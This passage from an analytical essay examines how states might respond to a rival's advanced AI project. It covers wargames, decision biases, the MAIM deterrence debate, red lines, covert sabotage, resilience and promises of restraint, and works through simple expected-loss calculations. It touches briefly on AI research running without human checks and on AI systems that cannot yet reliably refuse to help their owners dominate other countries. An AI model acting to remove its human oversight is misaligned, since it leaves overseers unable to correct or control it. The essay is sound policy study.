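Other games have tested reactions to a rival's AI more directly. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes an AI race game in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Prospect theory predicts this desperation, but Burdette and Demelash conclude that a state protecting a monopoly is relatively more likely to attack. In early 2023, crisis games for CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* randomly varied the conditions that experienced players faced, and the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on strategy. However, the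 AI in those games was far less powerful than AGI, and small games can easily miss a real effect.

RAND's Breakwater, from April 2026, has two players act as rival AI powers under uncertainty. A live opponent is useful for studying delay, because a rival can use the time to hide or harden its project, or to negotiate. The "Day After" exercises, by contrast, script the events of the second round.

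### How far players resemble presidents

RAND says its aim is preparedness, and it doesn't claim to predict what a government would do. Current or former government principals filled seven of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts filled 33. The organisers asked for only light role-play and identified the main themes from notes on the discussions, so their method can't measure how often officials would attack.

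War on the Rocks argues that the value of a game lies largely in how and why people reach their decisions, and recommends a discussion afterwards so that players can explain them. It also notes that no experiment can fully control for players' different backgrounds. A game lasts only an afternoon and its wars aren't real, so players feel almost none of the fear of blame that might restrain a president, and almost none of the exhaustion of a crisis that lasts for weeks.

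Experts can also assume too readily that a president would reason as they do. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes two people who doubted that Washington would wrongly blame China for an attack on the power grid and retaliate. One wrote that "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion". Both assumed that the president would weigh the evidence carefully. For the same reason, a game with 50 careful analysts can't show what one impulsive or unusually patient leader would do.

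Survey experiments have larger samples but simpler choices. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, told people in Britain and the United States that a country would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and randomly varied whether it was a democracy, along with other characteristics. In Britain, about 34% supported a preventive strike if the country wasn't a democracy, and 21% if it was. The American figures were about 53% and 42%. People felt less threatened by a democracy and had more moral objections to attacking it.

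An American president could therefore find substantial support for attacking an authoritarian rival's project, at least at first. But the survey removed most of the uncertainty that matters here, because respondents knew when the bomb would be ready and what a bomb does. A more useful experiment would vary how likely the AI was to be decisive, how likely the rival was to retaliate, and whether better intelligence was coming.

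Game designers could test for bias in the same way. CNAS (2026) recommends an exercise on intervening to stop a Chinese AGI. Its designers could tell only half of the groups that new intelligence was coming, then compare how long each half waited. If the groups with no intelligence to wait for waited just as long, that would be much better evidence of a bias towards delay than another historical case.

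### Do the biases cancel out?

Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007) that the biases psychologists have documented mostly favour hawkish advisers. Their examples include excessive optimism about victory, a tendency to see hostility in an opponent's behaviour, and a reluctance to accept a sure loss. Such biases would lead leaders to attack too often, but Edelstein's history suggests that leaders put off confronting rising powers for years.

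The two arguments mostly concern different stages of a rivalry. Kahneman and Renshon were describing leaders already in a confrontation and listening to advisers argue about force. In much of the history Edelstein covers, the confrontation was still far off. Counting the biases toward force and toward waiting can't show which have the stronger effect, since one strong bias can outweigh several weak ones, and nobody has measured them all in the same decision.

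Leaders' bias may plausibly shift from delay to haste as the danger comes closer. While a rival's AI seems distant, they can discount the loss, avoid blame and leave the current policy alone. Once they believe that decline is coming soon, they may overestimate what a strike would achieve and accept a deadline that somebody proposes. If so, a government might neglect intelligence, resilience and diplomacy while these take little money or effort, then rush into an attack when waiting a few more months would have been worthwhile. Averaging its decisions over the whole period could make it look unbiased, because the early delay and later haste could offset each other.

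## If a rival expects delay, can a threat to strike still deter it?

Even when waiting for better intelligence is the right decision at each review, a pattern of waiting can be dangerous if the rival knows about it. A rival that has seen several reviews end in a request for more intelligence can expect the same from the next one and plan accordingly. Most of the earlier calculations left this out because they assumed that the rival carries on with its project whatever the leader does.

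### A project that grows by a fifth

Suppose the leader reviews the rival's project every few months, and the project grows by 20% between reviews. The leader first sets p at 0.05 and then raises it in proportion to the project's size, though the real danger would probably not follow size so closely. As before, L = 100, C = 40 and a strike is certain to work.

| Review | Size of the project | p | Expected loss from doing nothing | Increase since the previous review |
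|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.05 | 5.0 | – |
| 4th | 2.1 | 0.10 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| 8th | 4.3 | 0.21 | 21.5 | 3.6 |
| 12th | 8.9 | 0.45 | 44.6 | 7.4 |

A leader who asks at each review whether the latest growth in the danger justifies a war will always answer no, because the loss from a war is 40 and the danger never grows by more than about 15 between reviews. The leader should instead compare the loss from a war with the total danger, which under the simple rule means striking at the twelfth review.

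A rival that knows this can stop after eleven steps, with a project more than seven times its original size. A more patient leader lets the rival grow its project further. If the leader always expects a perfect signal within six months, and sees a 20% chance that the window will close before then, striking at once makes sense only when p passes 0.77, at the fifteenth review. The rival can stop just before that review, with a project almost thirteen times its original size.

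The rival can also use the time to protect itself. If a strike's chance of success falls by two percentage points with each review, the simple rule leads to a strike at the fourteenth review instead of the twelfth. If it falls by five points with each review, a strike is never worthwhile.

Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". A government could do it deliberately, but it could also happen unplanned, because AI companies steadily add computing power for commercial reasons.

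### Clear lines and vague ones

The leader could announce a red line. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explains that a red line can make a threat more believable by specifying what will trigger retaliation and what form it will take. But the opponent also learns how far it can safely go, and a vaguer threat might have kept it further back.

Suppose the rival gains 3 from each step and would lose 50 if attacked. If the leader credibly promises to strike at the twelfth step, the rival takes eleven. Now suppose the rival knows only that the leader will strike at one of the next 20 steps, each equally likely. Its risk of attack is 5% at the first step and rises with each one, because fewer possible strike points remain. A step is worth taking only while the risk is below about 5.7%, so the rival stops after three.

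The vague threat works this well only because the rival is sure that the leader will strike at some point. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the leader will never strike, the risk of attack is 2.5% at the first step and still below 5% at the twentieth, so the rival takes all 20 steps. It also grows more confident with each step that passes without an attack, and after ten it puts the chance that the leader will never strike at two in three.

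Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague threats by pointing to America's hints that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. No rival seems willing to test how severe the attack would have to be. Delaney, in his essay for IAPS, gives the example of Russian drones near NATO countries. NATO has no exact rule for when to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody ever would. Both threats, though, are to respond to acts that everyone recognises as hostile. Building another data centre looks like ordinary business, so a rival has more reason to doubt that anyone would start a war over it.

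A leader known for hesitating may therefore want to make backing down difficult, perhaps by making a public promise that would be humiliating to break. Mueller mentions an extreme version, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's doomsday machine, which would retaliate without a human decision.

A leader that makes such a commitment gives up the freedom to wait and check. Suppose a project that crosses the line has a 0.3 chance of being decisive. Without a commitment, the leader would accept an expected loss of 30 rather than strike and lose 40, and the rival knows it. A commitment might keep the rival below the line. But suppose the leader's spies have a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting that the rival has crossed it. Over ten years, the leader has a 40% chance of attacking a rival that respected the limit, an expected loss of 16. If the rival crosses anyway, the leader has to strike,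 losing 40 to avoid an expected loss of 30. With these numbers, the commitment is better than making no threat only if it has at least a 42% chance of holding the rival back. If false alarms are twice as common, it needs a 72% chance.

### The argument over MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to hesitate much less than this. They predict that great powers will disable a threatening AI project rather than wait for a rival to turn superintelligence into a weapon.

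Wildeford and Delaney reply that nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI development has no equivalent moment. They also think a government would have to be very confident before striking that a rival's AI was about to give it a decisive advantage, and it might lack that confidence if its own AI was only slightly behind. At present, governments treat training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. The United States might also mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff. Or it might try to deter an attack by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding how far its AI had advanced. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines.

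Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr had already criticised the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mazarr summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack, and that intelligence about the rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence could also prevent an attack, so its rivals would have to act early, when their evidence was weakest. The three feared that this would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that the threat would make a rival stop, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as it would in an attack. It may as well carry on and hope it isn't attacked.

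In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened states would still misjudge each other and might attack sooner if they had never discussed limits. That is fair, but a doctrine that calls for every great power to prepare sabotage could also make sabotage more common.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line, and propose an "intelligence recursion" instead, meaning AI research carried out entirely by AI. The critic David Abecassis thought a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if they had reliable ways to check them.

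Even if there is enough time, a government may not be able to tell when a rival has crossed this threshold. Delaney calls even this threshold "quite fuzzy and continuous". AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic, and a company could move from AI-assisted work to full autonomy by removing one human check at a time.

Hendrycks and Khoja would answer a rival's small steps with small escalations. Mild sabotage could signal to the rival that it had gone too far, and if the rival responded by hardening its project and refusing to talk, that would confirm its hostile intentions. But hardening may reveal very little. Suppose 90% of decisive projects harden after sabotage, and so do 70% of harmless ones, because nobody wants to be sabotaged again. A leader who saw a project harden would then raise p only from 0.3 to 0.36, still below the break-even belief of 0.40.

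They have a better answer to the objection that a rival loses nothing by carrying on. Even a rival determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also choose a slower, less alarming method if its enemies threatened to strike specifically over recursion.

### Which parts of the threat does doubt weaken?

Delaney's essay for IAPS breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises. It takes China as the country making the threat and the United States as the one racing ahead, though the roles could be reversed:

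1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
2. If so, China attacks American AI development effectively enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Delaney multiplies these estimates to get about a 25% chance that MAIM accurately describes what will happen. The estimates are one researcher's, but they help show where uncertainty matters.

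Doubt about whether AI would be decisive weakens the first premise. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Even if Chinese spies tracked American progress accurately, they might fail to predict how it would affect China.

Unclear thresholds weaken the second premise most. If no particular advance requires a response, China can always wait for the next one, especially if it fears retaliation or expects to catch up.

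Uncertainty can strengthen or weaken the third premise. Americans who think that China is bluffing, or that its attacks won't slow them much, have a reason to press on. But they would also be unsure whether the confrontation would end in nuclear war, which is a strong reason to stop.

A threat can still be useful when its success is doubtful. Delaney's first two estimates imply a 42% chance that China would mount an effective attack. That risk might persuade an American president not to start racing, even one who wouldn't back down after an attack. If doubts about superintelligence halved the first estimate, that chance would fall to 21%.

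### Options between war and passivity

A leader who can't make a credible threat of war can still change the other numbers in the calculation:

| Option | Cost of an attack (C) | Loss if the AI is decisive (L) | Signal | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Lower while it stays secret | Unchanged | Worse if the rival becomes more secretive | Open longer if the project slows, but shorter if the rival hardens it |
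| Espionage and fast following | Unchanged | Lower | Better | Matters less |
| Export controls | Unchanged | Little change | Worse if the rival changes its methods | Open longer |
| Stronger nuclear forces | Perhaps lower | Lower | Unchanged | Matters less |
| Negotiation | Unchanged | Lower if the deal limits the rival's lead | Better with monitoring | Open longer if the limits hold |
| Resilience | Lower | Lower | Little change | Matters less |

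Fast following means letting the rival do the pioneering work and then copying it. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if China expected to make better use of the technology. Sabotaging American laboratories would then damage the research China wanted to copy. If this strategy reduced L from 100 to 60, the belief needed to justify an open strike would rise from 0.40 to 0.67. However, Delaney warns that China may have too little computing power to compete even with the same models. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing model weights is arguably a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

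Export controls on chips can extend the window for a strike by slowing the project. If they cut its growth from 20% to 10% between reviews, p would take 22 reviews instead of 12 to pass 0.40. But the rival may respond with new designs that need fewer chips and are harder for spies to follow. It may also retaliate. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* reports that China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earth minerals, and that it restricted exports of critical minerals during a recent trade dispute, then relaxed the restrictions. Severe controls could make war more likely, as the American oil embargo did with Japan in 1941.

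A country could also strengthen its nuclear forces to make coercion less likely to succeed, as Fearon's argument implies. It wouldn't need to know how good the rival's AI was, only that enough of its own weapons would survive. But Fearon warns that AGI might lead to more nuclear arms racing and to dangerous changes in how states control their weapons. Even if a government meant these steps as insurance, its rival could see them as preparation for a first strike.

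Negotiation might both improve the signal and limit growth. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are pessimistic about conventional arms control because civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable through measures such as distinct hardware. This could reduce confusion about weapons, but it would do less to settle whether a general-purpose model could become dangerous if its owner misused it.

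Delaney is more hopeful about a mutual slowdown. If China were frightened enough to attack American projects, it would probably also agree to limit its own, which would make it easier for the United States to accept limits. Both sides would still need a way to verify the deal, because each would be tempted to break it before the other did.

### Why sabotage may come first

A leader who keeps postponing war might still approve covert sabotage quite early. Suppose an operation would cost 3 if it stays secret and has a 20% chance of stopping the project. It becomes worthwhile once p passes 0.15, at the seventh review in the example, while an open strike isn't worthwhile until the twelfth. Mueller observes that some attacks on AI would be so cheap that even a very low chance of success might not deter an attacker.

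Secrecy also makes such attacks hard to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are part of agencies' normal work, so agencies may need little persuasion to carry out an attack. A leader can approve one operation without feeling that the country has gone to war.

But a very small risk of escalation can cancel the operation's benefit. At p = 0.3, the operation prevents an expected loss of 6 and causes a loss of 3, for a net benefit of 3. If a major war would cause a loss of 250, as in the earlier example, a 1.2% chance of starting one reduces that benefit to zero.

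Sabotage could escalate if the rival traced it and retaliated, or retaliated against a country it wrongly blamed. The rival might also see the attack as the start of a war, particularly if its armed forces or much of its economy relied on the damaged computers. If the operation failed, the attacker might try something more destructive, having already alerted the rival and perhaps lost its sources inside the project.

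Deniability also conflicts with the idea that sabotage can communicate a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, because the risk of losing the project deters anyway. But for early sabotage to send a message, the victim must at least recognise it as sabotage and understand what provoked it. If it blames a technical fault instead, it will fix the fault and continue.

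### Protecting one's own project

Each government also has to discourage attacks on its own AI. Mueller's 2025 framework describes three ways to do this. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to work, mainly by hiding, hardening or duplicating targets, though it can include striking the attacker's weapons first. "Threaten and respond" uses the prospect of retaliation to increase the harm an attacker expects. "Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive, for example through transparency or shared technology. In the running example, protection lowers the attacker's s, retaliation raises its C, and reassurance lowers the L it expects if it holds back.

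Each approach has problems. A government has to pay for protection in advance, and may get little for its money if it leaves one weak point. It can't easily make a credible threat to retaliate against small or anonymous attacks. Reassurance may fail if a government's actions contradict its words, because foreign audiences will usually believe the actions.

The approaches can also undermine each other. Mueller notes that a country can't both maximize its protection and stay vulnerable to reassure a rival. Which to prioritize is a major disagreement in the MAIM debate. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that could look like a drastic escalation, because rivals that can still reach each other's projects have less reason to panic. Mazarr wants states to harden and disperse their projects so that nobody expects to gain by attacking them.

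Frelinger and Mueller favour resilience. Their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A separate RAND paper suggests that even a modest advantage in resilience could help a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. If so, a leader has less reason to treat every rival breakthrough as a last chance to act.

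A rival's small steps are also less of a problem for this strategy, since a government can strengthen its power grid or computer networks without deciding which step went too far. But better protection at home may make a strike abroad look less risky, though if resilience halved both C and L, the break-even belief would still be 0.40. A rival might also notice that the country was preparing to withstand retaliation and wonder why. Mueller thinks many resilience measures pose little or no threat to others, but companies may resist them because they reduce efficiency.

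### Can a country promise restraint?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China supplement this resilience with a formal commitment not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would also improve their intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society for AI-related disasters. He calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

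Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Such gradual progress makes a threat hard to time, but he thinks it also makes the threat unnecessary, because no single advance would let one country dominate the other. His view is plausible, but in the example a series of 20% steps made the project nearly nine times as large, and progress could become much faster if AI takes over AI research. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change his conclusion.

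CSIS argues more broadly for restraint in American foreign policy. It holds that China's pursuit of AI dominance isn't an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. On this view, a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to endanger the country, so Washington could concentrate on its own economy and rely less on punitive trade measures. In the example, CSIS is arguing that L is small. But it largely assumes that AI won't overcome nuclear deterrence, so the argument won't reassure someone who disputes that.

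Even a government that sincerely intends restraint may struggle to prove it. Patell and Guest give two reasons. The "power shift problem" is the commitment problem again, since AI could make a country too powerful for anyone to punish. The "type shift problem" is that new leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once they can dominate others.

Making a sacrifice to show good faith doesn't necessarily solve this. An aggressive government might gain even more than a restrained one by avoiding an attack on its project, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifice and break its promise later. Patell and Guest see more potential in arrangements that penalize breaking the promise, such as placing assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it threatened another country's survival. But if AI made the United States vastly richer, the country might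 accept losing even a very large deposit.

They also consider building AI that refuses to help its owner overpower other countries. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a foreign government would need to know that the owner hadn't altered the system or hidden another one. The AI would also have to preserve the restriction in any successors it helped build.

These problems are most serious when a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival puts p, the probability of that advantage, at 0.45, and would lose 40 by striking to stop the American project. It expects to lose 45 by holding back, so it should attack. If a promise of restraint convinces the rival that there is at least a 12% chance Washington would not use the advantage against it, the expected loss from holding back falls below 40. If p is 0.9, the rival would have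 to put that chance above 55%. A rival that doubts AI will be decisive therefore needs less confidence in a promise of restraint to hold back.

Patell and Guest also point out that the promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs reassurance only until then. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can't trust a rival with superintelligence, and Mazarr concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

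Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, since that could frighten a rival into attacking. But he recognises that the American government has limited influence over this, because AI companies have strong incentives to make dramatic claims to attract investment.
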